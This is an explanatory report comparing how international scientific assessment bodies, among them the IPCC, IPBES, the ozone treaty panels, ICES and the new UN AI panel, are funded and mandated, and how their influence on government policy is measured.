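# Resources, mandates and influence in international scientific assessment bodies, and what they imply for an AI panel

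## How scientific assessment bodies are organised and paid for

International scientific assessment bodies are standing panels, committees and platforms that review existing research and report on it to governments. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Others cover the ozone layer, fish stocks, biodiversity and chemicals, and in August 2025 the United Nations added one for artificial intelligence. A typical body has a small paid staff and far more unpaid experts, and governments commission and receive its work. The bodies differ most in who pays and in what governments have to do with the results.

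The year from July 2025 to July 2026 showed how widely assessment bodies differ in organisation and funding. Three panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer. The parties are the states bound by the treaty, and they take its decisions at regular meetings. The panels have little money and rely on volunteers, but their place in the treaty's decisions is secure. Article 6, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, requires the parties to re-examine their controls at least every four years in light of the available science, technology and economics, and to convene expert panels beforehand to report on them.

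Delegates from 127 member governments attended the first full meeting of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in Geneva in February 2026. They adjourned after five days without rules of procedure, a site for the secretariat or a fund to receive contributions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had forty experts and, by July 2026, a preliminary report, but no new money from the UN budget. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments asked the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates".

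The comparison includes three more bodies. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), founded in 1902, advises governments around the North Atlantic on how much fish their fleets can safely catch. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, is the closest equivalent to the IPCC for nature. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee has a much narrower remit than the new chemicals panel. It examines one chemical at a time and advises the parties to the Stockholm Convention on whether to restrict it.

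### What an assessment is

An *assessment* is an expert review of existing research, written to inform decisions. In its guide for authors, IPBES rules out new primary research but lets authors re-analyse existing data and models to answer a specific question. Authors also have to judge how strong the evidence is, where it conflicts, and what is still unknown. A journal review article may do much of this too, but an assessment is requested by decision-makers, who have usually commented on the drafts.

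Nobody is obliged to follow a scientific assessment, which distinguishes it from regulation. The ozone treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel can compare substitutes for a refrigerant, but its terms of reference bar it from recommending policy or judging the merit of national plans. IPBES describes its findings as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and the General Assembly used almost the same words for the AI panel. ICES comes closest to regulating, since its advice on a fish stock is often a specific catch in tonnes, but ministers set the catch limit and can set it higher.

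Assessment is also meant to be separate from negotiation. Members of the ozone technology panel take no instructions from governments or companies, and a serving representative of a party cannot sit on it. Members of the AI panel likewise serve in a personal capacity. Yet many bodies let governments negotiate the summary of a report, though not its chapters, which makes the separation hard to keep.

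### One report from request to delivery

IPBES's report on business and biodiversity, which governments approved in February 2026, involved nearly every kind of actor in this field. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity requested it in 2018, asking the platform to examine how productive sectors affect nature and what measures exist for tracking the effect. Such requests go to the *secretariat*, the permanent paid staff who organise a body's meetings, reports and money. IPBES's secretariat, based in Bonn, compiles the requests. Two small elected groups, a Bureau for administration and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel for science, then rank them. According to IPBES, these groups also make a first estimate of each assessment's cost and feasibility.

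The *plenary*, the meeting of all member governments that governs the body, makes the decision. In 2019 it agreed to have this assessment scoped, and in July 2022 it approved the scoping report, a document that normally sets out the policy questions, an outline of every chapter, the timetable and the cost. Governments thus settled what the report would be about before its authors began writing.

The expert panel chose the authors from names put forward by governments and other organisations. Under IPBES's procedures, no more than a fifth may come from the organisations' lists. For this report the platform announced 80 experts from 35 countries, all unpaid. Three co-chairs led the work. Coordinating lead authors ran the chapters, lead authors wrote them, and review editors, normally two to a chapter, checked how the writers dealt with criticism.

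People with full-time jobs elsewhere cannot easily organise a project of this size, and a secretariat soon has too few staff to do it for them. IPBES's plenary recognised this in 2013 and turned to *technical support units*, small paid teams that support the experts writing a report and are usually hosted and part-funded by a government or institute. IPBES's *Report on the institutional arrangements established to operationalize technical support* (2018) counts even a single dedicated person as a unit. Each unit formally belongs to the secretariat and answers to its head, but its staff work in other organisations' offices, in Trondheim, Bogotá, Pretoria or Tokyo, and are often not on the secretariat's payroll.

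Outside experts reviewed the first draft of IPBES's business report between July and September 2024, and governments did an additional review of the summary in May and June 2025. IPBES received over 6,000 comments. Its rules require it to publish them with the authors' responses, so readers can see what a government or company wanted changed and whether the authors changed it.

The plenary then met in Manchester from 3 to 8 February 2026. It *accepted* the chapters, judging them comprehensive and balanced without debating their wording. It *approved* the summary for policymakers, which governments went through line by line until nobody objected. Approval took five days and several evenings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) records disagreement over, among other things, how much responsibility businesses bear for their effects on nature and whether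 to give figures by sector for environmentally harmful finance. IPBES wants the report's leading authors in the room during approval to keep the negotiated text consistent with the chapters. The summary came out on 9 February, and the convention whose parties had asked for it presented the findings to its own scientific advisers.

The report took more than seven years from request to delivery. IPBES classes it as "fast-track", but that label covers only the writing stage, which should take two years instead of the standard four and in this case took almost three. In *Nature's Role in Global Economy Often Overlooked & Undervalued* (2025), IPBES put the total cost at more than $1.5 million, which presumably excludes the working time of the 80 authors.

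A secretariat seldom has a legal existence of its own, so a larger body, the *host organisation*, employs the staff and applies its own financial rules. For IPBES this is the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), while the German government provides the secretariat's offices in Bonn. When France lent IPBES a member of staff in 2018, it signed the agreement with UNEP. This kind of arrangement was a major reason the chemicals panel's fund failed in Geneva. The interim secretariat explained that UNEP's rules would govern spending. Some delegations refused to accept this, citing a clause against conditional contributions in the panel's founding document, and one delegate worried that conditions could undermine the panel's scientific independence.

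### The ways of paying

Most bodies keep their cash contributions in a *trust fund*, an account that the host organisation usually controls. How the money gets there matters more, and so does how much support never passes through the account.

An *assessed contribution* is a payment set for each member by an agreed scale. The parties to the Montreal Protocol fund its secretariat this way, using a scale based on the one for the UN's own budget. A body with assessed income can plan several years ahead and does not have to please any one donor. However, all the members have to agree on the total, which gives the member least willing to pay a lot of influence over it. Some members will also pay late.

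A *voluntary contribution* is one whose size and timing the giver decides. Britain gave IPBES £1.3 million in 2025 and pledged £500,000 for 2026. New bodies start with voluntary funding largely because it commits nobody and is therefore the easiest kind to agree on. However, it leaves them dependent on a few governments. In 2026, IPBES's plenary noted with concern how few of its members pay into the fund, at the same session where it had to deal with the loss of the United States. The General Assembly has also invited voluntary contributions for the AI panel from states, companies and foundations, on condition that they are publicly disclosed. Disclosure will show who pays, but it will not stop a technology company from paying for a panel that assesses its products.

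Donors who want more say can make an *earmarked contribution*, money that the body may spend only on a named purpose. Germany, for example, topped up the salary of an information systems assistant in Bonn so that a half-time post could become full-time. A ministry can easily defend such a gift at home because it can point to what the money bought. If many donors do this, they fund popular projects but leave the accounts department without money, and the work programme drifts towards donors' preferences.

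An *in-kind contribution* is support given as staff, expert time, venues or data instead of cash. Norway's environment agency provided two full-time professionals, an administrator and office space for IPBES's work on training. In 2018 France lent IPBES a professional fundraiser. Cash and in-kind support are often combined. When IPBES (2024) sought a host for the unit supporting its assessment of spatial planning, it expected the host to contribute $150,000 a year in kind, matching the cash from the trust fund. Governments that could never get a new subscription through their budget process can often provide staff or office space. But in-kind support is hard to redirect when priorities change, and it can end when the host institute reorganises. It also favours countries with well-staffed institutes, although IPBES has found hosts in Colombia, Mexico and South Africa.

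The last method is *payment by the user*, in which whoever wants advice orders and pays for it. The European Commission, for example, pays ICES for regular advice on catches in European waters. A customer who has paid for advice and needs it by a fixed date to set next year's limits is likely to read it. The weakness of this method is that it leaves out questions no customer wants to ask. A large customer may also expect a say in how the body words its advice, so rules on independence matter more here than under the other methods.

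### Resources and mandate

All of these are ways of providing *resources*: cash, staff, expert time and data. Data rarely appear in a body's accounts, but ICES could not advise on a single stock without the catch records and research voyages that its member countries pay for. A body's *mandate* is the formal text that sets out what it must do, who may ask it questions and who must consider its answers.

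The ozone panels have a demanding mandate. The parties to the Montreal Protocol request assessments every four years, can add tasks at any of their meetings, and must assess their controls afterwards. IPBES has a detailed procedure for deciding who may request an assessment but a much less detailed one for what follows, since no member government has to act on an approved report or reply to it. The AI panel must produce one summary report a year, present it at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. This gives it a regular audience, but the resolution does not oblige governments to respond and only encourages UN agencies to take the panel's work into consideration.

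A mandate does little by itself. The chemicals panel has five agreed functions, from scanning for new hazards to sharing information with countries, but Geneva Environment Network's *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals* shows that it still had no work programme in November 2026. Its members had met informally in Bangkok the month before to work on the draft rules, and the first session had not yet resumed. Money without a mandate is rarer, perhaps because governments seldom pay for long for advice nobody requested.

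Comparisons are complicated because governments may fund a body well when they already listen to it, in which case a large budget would be a sign of influence and not its cause. A strong mandate may likewise reflect an existing wish to act. Looking at bodies that combine budgets and mandates differently helps to address this problem. The ones described here are treaty panels that rely on volunteers, a council that sells advice, a platform funded by donations, and a narrow committee alongside a broad panel that has barely started work. They are also closer in scale to a panel of forty people than the IPCC is.

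There are very few international scientific assessment bodies, and two of them, the chemicals panel and the AI panel, are too young to have much of a record. The others differ in far more than budget and mandate. When governments began to control ozone-depleting chemicals, only a few companies made them and substitutes were within reach. Bodies advising on fisheries or biodiversity have had no such advantage.

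## What counts as policy influence, and how it is measured

*Policy influence* is a change in what governments decide or do that would not have happened without an expert body's work. It is hard to judge because nobody can observe what governments would have decided if the body had never reported. If governments ban a chemical a year after a panel reports on it, the panel may have changed their minds, or they may have been about to act anyway. An expert body can therefore easily get too much credit for a policy that circumstances already favoured.

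Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, began with almost the same definition but found it too narrow. Assessments often work slowly, by changing what people believe about a problem or which solutions they consider, and a count of new policies misses this. So they looked for changes anywhere in an "issue domain", meaning the people and institutions concerned with a problem, along with their beliefs, aims and policies. One of their cases is the Villach assessment of 1985, which transformed the debate on climate change where earlier assessments had failed to, although governments did not adopt a climate treaty until 1992.

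The wider definition includes more, but it makes bodies hard to compare because almost any report changes somebody's beliefs. It is simpler to treat a change of belief as a route to influence and count it only when it affects a decision, but then any judgment of a recent report's influence stays provisional for years.

Several things that are easier to observe than influence can be mistaken for it. *Output* is what a body produces, such as reports and workshops. Media attention is also easy to count. IPBES's social media impressions, for example, rose from 41 million in 2020 to 146 million in 2022, according to *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), an external review by experts nominated by member governments. *Uptake* is visible use of a body's work, such as a citation in a law, plan or treaty decision. Environmental results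 depend on much besides policy. A fish stock can recover because the water has cooled, or shrink even though ministers followed the scientific advice on catch limits exactly.

### Three hard cases

The influence of scientific advice is the difference between the decision made and the one that would have been made without it. Suppose that scientists advise a catch limit of 100,000 tonnes, and every minister quotes the figure before agreeing on 130,000. If the ministers would have chosen 130,000 anyway, the advice had no influence, even though they all cited it. If the fishing industry would otherwise have persuaded them to set the limit at 160,000, the advice lowered it by 30,000 tonnes. The published figures give only the gap between the advised and adopted limits, which is the same in both cases.

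If the advice asks for what governments already wanted, all three numbers are the same, so compliance is perfect and influence is zero. But governments are rarely united. An environment ministry that wants a ban may need an independent report to get it past the finance ministry. If the ban would have failed without the report, the report had influence, even though the ministry that requested it learned nothing from it. A report that brings a ban forward by five years also has influence, though a list of adopted bans would not show it.

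Influence is hardest to detect when a report stops a bad decision. If a government drops a draft regulation after reading an assessment, there may be no law, citation or announcement. The evidence lies in drafts, minutes and the memories of the officials involved. The definition fully counts this case as influence, but most measures miss it. The definition would also count a report that stopped a good decision, since influence doesn't depend on being right.

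### Relevance, credibility and fairness

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that decision-makers use information only if they find it relevant, credible and fair, or in the paper's terms salient, credible and legitimate. Information is relevant if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Information is credible if the user considers it scientifically sound. Most ministers cannot check a model themselves, so they go by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Information is fair if the user believes that the process was unbiased and took account of their concerns.

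All three are judgements by particular users, so one report can succeed with some and fail with others. In one case study collected by Clark and colleagues, global reports on climate change and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in richer countries.

Cash and colleagues also argue that each quality must reach a threshold, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Their example of missing relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s, which covered questions that hardly interested its main intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, who largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with fairness, because participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists and perspectives it included.

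Raising one quality can lower another. Letting officials help choose the questions makes the answers more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Excluding officials protects credibility but makes it more likely that scientists will answer questions nobody in government is asking. Wider participation makes a process fairer, but it can reframe the issue in a way that no longer helps a particular user. IPBES's line-by-line approval of summaries is an example of these tensions. Stott and colleagues' respondents valued it as a source of legitimacy and scientific credibility, but said that the sessions were becoming more adversarial and that delegates were challenging some of the assessment authors' findings.

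The qualities can also increase together. Before the collapse of the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, assessments drew on catch rates from the offshore fleet and had no comparable way to use inshore fishermen's reports of declining catches. Using these reports would have made the assessments both fairer and more accurate. Cash and colleagues found that a division of labour worked in south-west Nebraska, where farmers and water managers chose the questions for a model of the local aquifer and scientists kept control of the modelling and peer review.

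The main criticism is that the account is hard to test. Cash and colleagues maintain that thresholds exist but do not say where they lie, and they allow them to vary by issue and over time. Once a report has failed, an investigator can nearly always find someone who thought it irrelevant, doubtful or unfair. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) call the concepts hazy and observe that evaluators rarely apply them systematically. Even proponents differ on how much the concepts explain. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Information as Influence*, write that these judgements determine whether an audience changes its behaviour, whereas the 2006 chapter calls them "necessary, but not sufficient" and describes its aim as exploring propositions, leaving tests to later scholars.

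Some direct evidence also goes against the account. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than seventy interviews with policy-makers in the urban water sector, and reports that the three criteria were a poor predictor of their concerns. The policy-makers cared whether research was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible, and gave credibility and legitimacy much lower priority. This supports the emphasis on relevance but weakens the claim that all three are needed. However, water officials may take the soundness of their usual advisers for granted, and a delegation reading a report by foreign scientists is less likely to do so. The account remains useful as a checklist of what may have gone wrong when governments ignore a report. It does not measure influence, because a relevant, sound and fair report can still fail to change policy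 when a powerful industry opposes it.

### The measures in use

Citations are the easiest measure of policy influence to collect, especially with databases such as Overton, which indexes policy documents and the research they cite. The totals need to be broken down by publisher, because many of the citing documents don't come from governments. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* counts 513 policy documents since 2015 that mention this index of wildlife populations, but governments published only 171 of them. *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team* reports that 43 per cent of the team's outputs appeared in policy documents. For the most-cited output, 45 per cent of the citing documents came from think tanks and 25 per cent from governments.

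Policy citations are also unevenly distributed. In *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, 67 of 110 health articles had no policy citations, while one had 25, and most of the citing organisations were in Britain and other rich countries. Citations also take time to accumulate, so *Uncovering drivers of climate research in policy with pretrained language models*, which uses data from 2024, leaves out articles published after 2021.

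A decision may cite a report while declining to endorse it, and officials may use a finding without naming its source. In treaty decisions, much of the meaning depends on the choice of verb. After IPBES and the IPCC co-sponsored a workshop on biodiversity and climate change in 2021, IPBES's plenary thanked the organisers but did not "welcome" or even "take note of" the report. A search for mentions would still count that decision as evidence of influence.

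The *share of recommendations adopted* is more closely tied to government decisions. It suits bodies that make separate recommendations for governments to accept or reject, but not those whose mandates bar them from recommending policy. It gives a minor recommendation the same weight as one that costs an industry billions. It also rewards caution, since a committee that recommends only what it expects governments to accept will score well but have little influence.

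The *gap between advised and adopted limits*, D − A in the fishing example, measures how far the two limits differ as well as whether they do, and researchers can track it across many stocks and years. A shrinking gap is encouraging but ambiguous, because ministers may have moved towards the advice or the advice may have moved towards what ministers would accept. A gap of zero is also weak evidence of influence if the fleet could not have caught more fish.

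*Surveys* ask decision-makers directly. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, which deals with policy trials, argues that surveys are practical because so many things affect a decision that proving an effect on it is difficult, while asking officials for their views is easy. Surveys can also pick up changes of mind that have not yet affected a decision. But people may misremember what persuaded them, and those who reply tend to be those who already care. In the survey for Stott and colleagues, which went to IPBES's own audiences, 88 per cent of respondents agreed that the platform upheld its principle of policy relevance. The reviewers nevertheless concluded from all their evidence that it should do more to make its work relevant and specific to policy.

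*Process tracing* reconstructs a decision step by step from drafts, minutes and interviews to find where the assessment changed it. It comes closest to the definition of influence because researchers can check rival explanations. The case is fairly strong if a clause first appears in the draft written after the report came out and officials with no reason to flatter the panel attribute it to the report. *Honest advocacy for nature* uses a related method to explain why the Lawton Review of nature conservation in England affected a government White Paper, combining interviews with a comparison of keywords in the two documents. The interviewees credited the rigour of the science and the framing, but also favourable political timing, so it is unclear how much the government would have done anyway. Process tracing is also slow and expensive, and researchers are tempted to choose successful cases.

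### What IPBES counts

IPBES's governments have agreed on indicators for its work on training, data, Indigenous and local knowledge, policy support and scenarios. Stott and colleagues sorted all 45 by type and reported that nearly 80 per cent counted activities or outputs, though their table gives 34 of the 45, or 76 per cent. They classed about 20 per cent as outcome indicators and one as a measure of impact. Most had no targets, and only three had explicit time frames.

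Even the more ambitious indicators do not measure influence. One outcome indicator is how often IPBES's assessments cite reports from its own workshops on Indigenous and local knowledge. The only impact indicator measures uptake, by counting how often environmental treaty bodies mention the assessments in their decisions, reports and other documents. IPBES could do well on indicators like these even if no government changed anything.

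IPBES also keeps an impact database, TRACK, which held 617 entries in October 2025. Governments' contact points and other interested parties submit the entries. Some are specific enough to investigate, such as the claim that IPBES's work triggered updates to the European Union's list of invasive species. Because submission is voluntary, the number of entries depends partly on how keen contributors are, and there is little reason to submit one when a ministry reads an assessment and does nothing. Stott and colleagues found the database invaluable for sharing experience, but judged that it gave no systematic or consistent way to measure what IPBES contributes to policy. They also acknowledged that such measurement is difficult because policies have many sources and do not always cite them.

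### A measure for each field

The choice of measure depends mainly on how specific the advice is. Advice given as a number in tonnes can be compared directly with the decision, but a general finding about the causes of biodiversity loss cannot.

| Field | Decision to examine | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Changes to the treaty's controls | Process tracing from the panels' reports to the parties' decisions | Cheap substitutes might have produced the same controls |
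| Fisheries | Annual catch limits | Gap between advised and adopted limits, over many stocks and years | Nobody knows the limit ministers would have set without advice |
| Biodiversity | Treaty decisions and national plans | Citations for uptake, then process tracing of selected decisions | Researchers may trace only the successes |
| Chemicals, one at a time | Whether the parties restrict a chemical | Share of recommendations adopted, and the delay before adoption | The committee may avoid proposals that would fail |
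| Artificial intelligence | National laws and international agreements | Citations for now, process tracing later | Hardly any decisions to trace yet |

The broad chemicals panel is not in the table because it has not yet produced an assessment. For the AI panel, it is useful to record what governments propose before each annual report comes out. Otherwise, anyone who later estimates what governments would have done without the panel will have to rely on officials' memories.

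## Assessment required by treaty: the ozone panels

The text of the Montreal Protocol links expert reports to government decisions, which makes the reports' influence easier to trace than in most fields. Article 6 requires the parties to review the treaty's control measures every four years, starting in 1990. These measures limit how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume. The parties must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels then have a year to report.

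Under Article 2, the parties may, on the basis of such an assessment, *adjust* the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every party without further ratification, whereas adding a chemical to the treaty takes an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The treaty allows a two-thirds vote on adjustments if consensus fails, but the parties had never resorted to a vote by July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

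Neither article obliges the parties to tighten anything, but the review takes place at a meeting that has the power to act on it.

### The panels and their cycle

The parties set up three panels in 1989. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and the gases that damage it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what extra ultraviolet radiation does to health, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the technology panel) judges whether industries can manage without a controlled chemical and at what cost. It has five specialist committees, for refrigeration, foams, fire suppression, medical and chemical uses, and methyl bromide, a fumigant that kills pests in soil and stored goods.

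A July addendum to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) lists 19 members on the technology panel in 2026 and 123 on its committees, which have between 14 and 38 each. Some people sit on both the panel and a committee. The environmental effects panel has 32 members. For the science panel, the addendum gives only the 66 people who attend the review meeting, though many more scientists write and review the report. Nine of the technology panel's 19 members come from developing countries, compared with only six of the 32 on environmental effects, and the trust fund pays for just six experts from developing countries to attend the science review.

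A cycle begins when the parties agree terms of reference, which set out what each panel must address and by when. After the 2022 assessment, the panels' co-chairs spent two days in London in April 2023 working on a synthesis, a single report combining the three panels' assessments. The parties then set the terms for the current cycle, which covers the 2026 assessment. The science panel's steering committee met in York in April 2025 to plan its report. All three panels finish at the end of 2026, and the parties will consider the results in Nairobi in October 2027, when they should also set the terms for the 2030 assessment.

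Stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, is one topic that has passed through the cycle. The parties wanted the 2022 assessment to cover it, the science panel gave it a chapter, and the parties adopted a decision on it in October 2023.

The panels also report on progress every year. Each summer, the technology panel's experts present their results, including those of any extra tasks, to a working group of all the parties. At the July 2025 session, according to IISD, the panel's latest report informed the discussions and its experts helped delegates negotiate draft decisions. In July 2026, delegates questioned the panel and its committees over three days. A minister's adviser who doubts a cost estimate can therefore question its author months before the parties decide.

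### Tighter controls from 1990

The 1987 treaty was modest. It required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, by the end of the century, and to freeze their use of halons, used to put out fires. The first panels reported in 1989, and the technology experts concluded that industry could eliminate nearly all use of the controlled CFCs by 2000. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to phase them out by then. They also added ten more CFCs and two solvents to the treaty, and created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply. Two years later in Copenhagen, they brought the CFC phase-out forward to 1996 and added methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many firms were adopting as substitutes.

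*Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), by the policy scholar Edward Parson, makes the fullest case that the panels helped to cause this. Parson argues that scientific and technical assessment played different roles. An international scientific assessment in the mid-1980s settled enough of the dispute that negotiators stopped fighting over rival national reports. Technical assessment was harder, because the people who knew whether substitutes would work were employees of the companies that made or used CFCs. Before 1987 those companies had strong reasons to be pessimistic, and attempts to assess the alternatives got little useful information from them.

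The treaty changed firms' incentives. Once a firm had to cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, it wanted to know how others were managing, and a seat on a committee gave its engineers access to the best people in the field. Working with their peers also made it harder for engineers to exaggerate the difficulties. The committees could therefore report, with some authority, that larger cuts were feasible. The parties tightened the limits, more firms needed solutions, and the next reports had more to draw on. In Parson's account, the panels' influence came from this repeated exchange between regulation and industrial problem-solving, more than from any single report.

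The sequence of events supports part of this. In March 1988, before the treaty panels existed, a NASA-led review reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. The European Community backed a phase-out in March 1989. So governments and companies were already moving towards a full ban when the first panel reports appeared. The 1996 date is also hard to attribute to the panels, since the United States had committed in February 1992 to ending production by the end of 1995. But these announcements could not provide evidence that thousands of separate users could meet the new dates. The technology panel assessed that question, and its influence most likely lay there.

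### Exemptions from a ban

A ban usually leaves some users with no substitute, and the treaty lets the parties exempt them. A government nominates the use and the quantity it wants. The relevant committee reviews whether a technically and economically feasible alternative exists, and the technology panel forwards the committee's recommendation to the parties, who decide. The procedure favours the experts' view because the ban applies unless the parties agree otherwise. A government must therefore justify its request, and its case is weak if the committee has found an alternative.

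Methyl bromide was the hardest test. Developed countries were due to stop using it in 2005 except for critical uses, and the United States asked for large exemptions for its strawberry and tomato growers, among others. The committee had to judge whether alternatives were economically feasible for particular crops in particular soils, with no agreed threshold for how much extra cost was too much. European governments wanted a lower ceiling. The parties could not agree at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary one in March 2004, where they allowed the United States about 35 per cent of its 1991 level for 2005. This was more than the 30 per cent that the ordinary schedule allowed it in 2004, the year before the ban.

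Late in 2004 the parties revised the committee's working procedures. The American exemption then shrank year by year and ended after 2016. Judging by this record, the advice did not bind a powerful government determined to protect its farmers, but the annual review made that government defend a smaller request each time. Nobody can say how much of the decline came from the review and how much from growers finding alternatives for their own reasons.

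The treaty sets no limit on methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment, when exporters fumigate goods to kill pests before they cross a border. The committee also reports on these uses, and in July 2026 it told the parties that effective and safer alternatives exist, that such uses and emissions continue unabated, and that concentrations in the atmosphere have stopped falling as a result. New Zealand and China have sharply cut their consumption over the past decade, while India and Pakistan have greatly increased theirs. By contrast, the world has phased out 62,000 tonnes of methyl bromide from the uses that the treaty does limit. The same experts studied both kinds of use, but their advice could affect a decision only on the controlled ones. The comparison is imperfect because quarantine is also technically harder, with fewer alternatives than pre-shipment treatment.

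### Estimating what the fund needs

The Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs developing countries incur in meeting the treaty's limits, such as converting a factory to a new refrigerant. Richer countries refill it every three years. Before they negotiate each refill, a task force of the technology panel estimates how much the fund will need, which is the panel's task most directly tied to governments' spending.

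The task force estimated that the fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) sets out the calculation. Between $451 million and $573 million would go on phasing out HCFCs, which developing countries must complete by 2030. Another $702 million to $1.053 billion would go on reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties brought them under the treaty with the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Standard activities and support for national offices account for $129 million in both the low and high estimates. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from assumptions about the cost of each tonne of reduction and whether the fund pays for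 more of the HFC work early.

In July 2026, donors objected that the estimate was too high, while recipients objected that it was too low. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted figures based on countries' actual consumption, not on the treaty's baselines, which the task force had used. The United States accused the task force of costing "scenarios that are maximalist". Australia added that the previous three-year package had far exceeded what developing countries needed. Small states such as Cuba replied that training and other fixed costs are a heavier burden for countries that use little refrigerant, and Bahrain and Nigeria were among those who said that the estimate left out costs of compliance. When questioned, the panel conceded that it had been optimistic to assume that 19 developing countries would ratify the Kigali Amendment.

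After five days, the working group gave the task force an agreed list of assumptions to vary. The revised range was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so each end fell by only about 4 per cent.

The parties settled on $695 million at their thirty-eighth meeting, in Kigali in November 2026, which is 57 per cent of the low end of the revised range. Of this, $335 million is left over from earlier years and $360 million is new contributions. About half of the previous package of $965 million was also carried over, so new money has fallen by roughly a quarter. Many delegates thought the amount fell short of what countries will need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), while the Ozone Secretariat described the support as adequate.

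The panel may have had more influence than a comparison of the advised and adopted figures suggests, since donors might have paid even less without an estimate. But the amount left unspent gives weight to donors' complaint that earlier funding had exceeded countries' capacity to spend it. The estimate gave both sides the same categories and assumptions to argue over, but it did not persuade finance ministries to accept the total.

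At the same meeting, the parties readily accepted advice that carried no such cost. Canada had submitted a technology that destroys unwanted refrigerants in a jet of superheated steam. The chemicals committee judged it a distinct technology that the parties might wish to approve for concentrated sources, and they approved it.

### What the panels cost

The secretariat's July addendum gives four years of costs for experts from developing countries to travel to panel and committee meetings. The treaty's trust fund covers this travel.

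| Year | Funded trips | Travel | Venues, catering and field trips | Both as a share of trust fund spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | $161,038 | $36,086 | 4% |
| 2023 | 61 | $276,294 | $19,107 | 5% |
| 2024 | 63 | $179,175 | $34,224 | 4% |
| 2025 | 78 | $316,434 | $22,263 | 6% |

The travel cost about $4,060 a trip in 2025. Travel, venues and catering together cost $338,697, out of trust fund spending of $5.53 million. A further $63,102 paid for 18 trips by panel experts to the parties' own meetings, which brings the total to about $402,000, or 7 per cent of the fund's spending.

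That is a low price for three standing panels and five committees, because others pay most of the cost. The experts receive no fee, and their employers pay their salaries. The figures also exclude the secretariat staff who organise the work. Experts from developed countries have to find their own fares, although other sources, chiefly a project funded by the European Union, paid for five such trips to panel meetings in 2025. The largest omission is the research itself. National agencies pay for the satellite, aircraft and ground station measurements that the science panel assesses, and without those measurements the panel would have little to report.

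Free venues account for much of the saving on meetings. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization lent rooms in London to three committees and a working group, and a Swiss research institute hosted the science panel's planning meeting. Two makers of cooling equipment, Danfoss in Denmark and Midea in China, hosted the refrigeration committee. In 2024 the foams committee met at the offices of a trade association whose members make the raw materials for polyurethane foam.

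A room for three days is a small favour, and members of the technology panel have to declare their interests, but the hospitality shows how much the panel depends on the industries it assesses. Parson sees that dependence as the source of the panel's knowledge, but it can also make the panel's neutrality harder to defend. In July 2026 the panel told delegates that the public wrongly regards all PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds that includes some refrigerants, as equally persistent and toxic. It called for more consistent regulation that reflects differences between individual substances. The panel may be right about the chemistry, but manufacturers would also welcome its conclusion. When the European Union, which is preparing its own proposal on PFAS, questioned the panel about these remarks, the panel replied that it was always "policy neutral".

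The terms of nine of the panel's 19 members, including two of the three co-chairs, expire at the end of 2026, although the parties may reappoint them. The panel told delegates that experts struggle to get travel money from their governments, and it asked for help finding younger members and more women.

### The trust fund and its shrinking balance

Each year the parties approve a budget for the trust fund and a separate total for contributions, which they divide by the agreed scale. The two totals need not match. In the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, when few people travelled, the secretariat spent only about half of its budget, and by the end of 2021 the fund held $11.6 million in cash. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Proposed budgets for 2026 and 2027 of the Trust Fund* (2025), the parties chose to reduce this balance by approving contributions well below the budget. For 2022 they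 set contributions at $2.6 million and the budget at $5.9 million.

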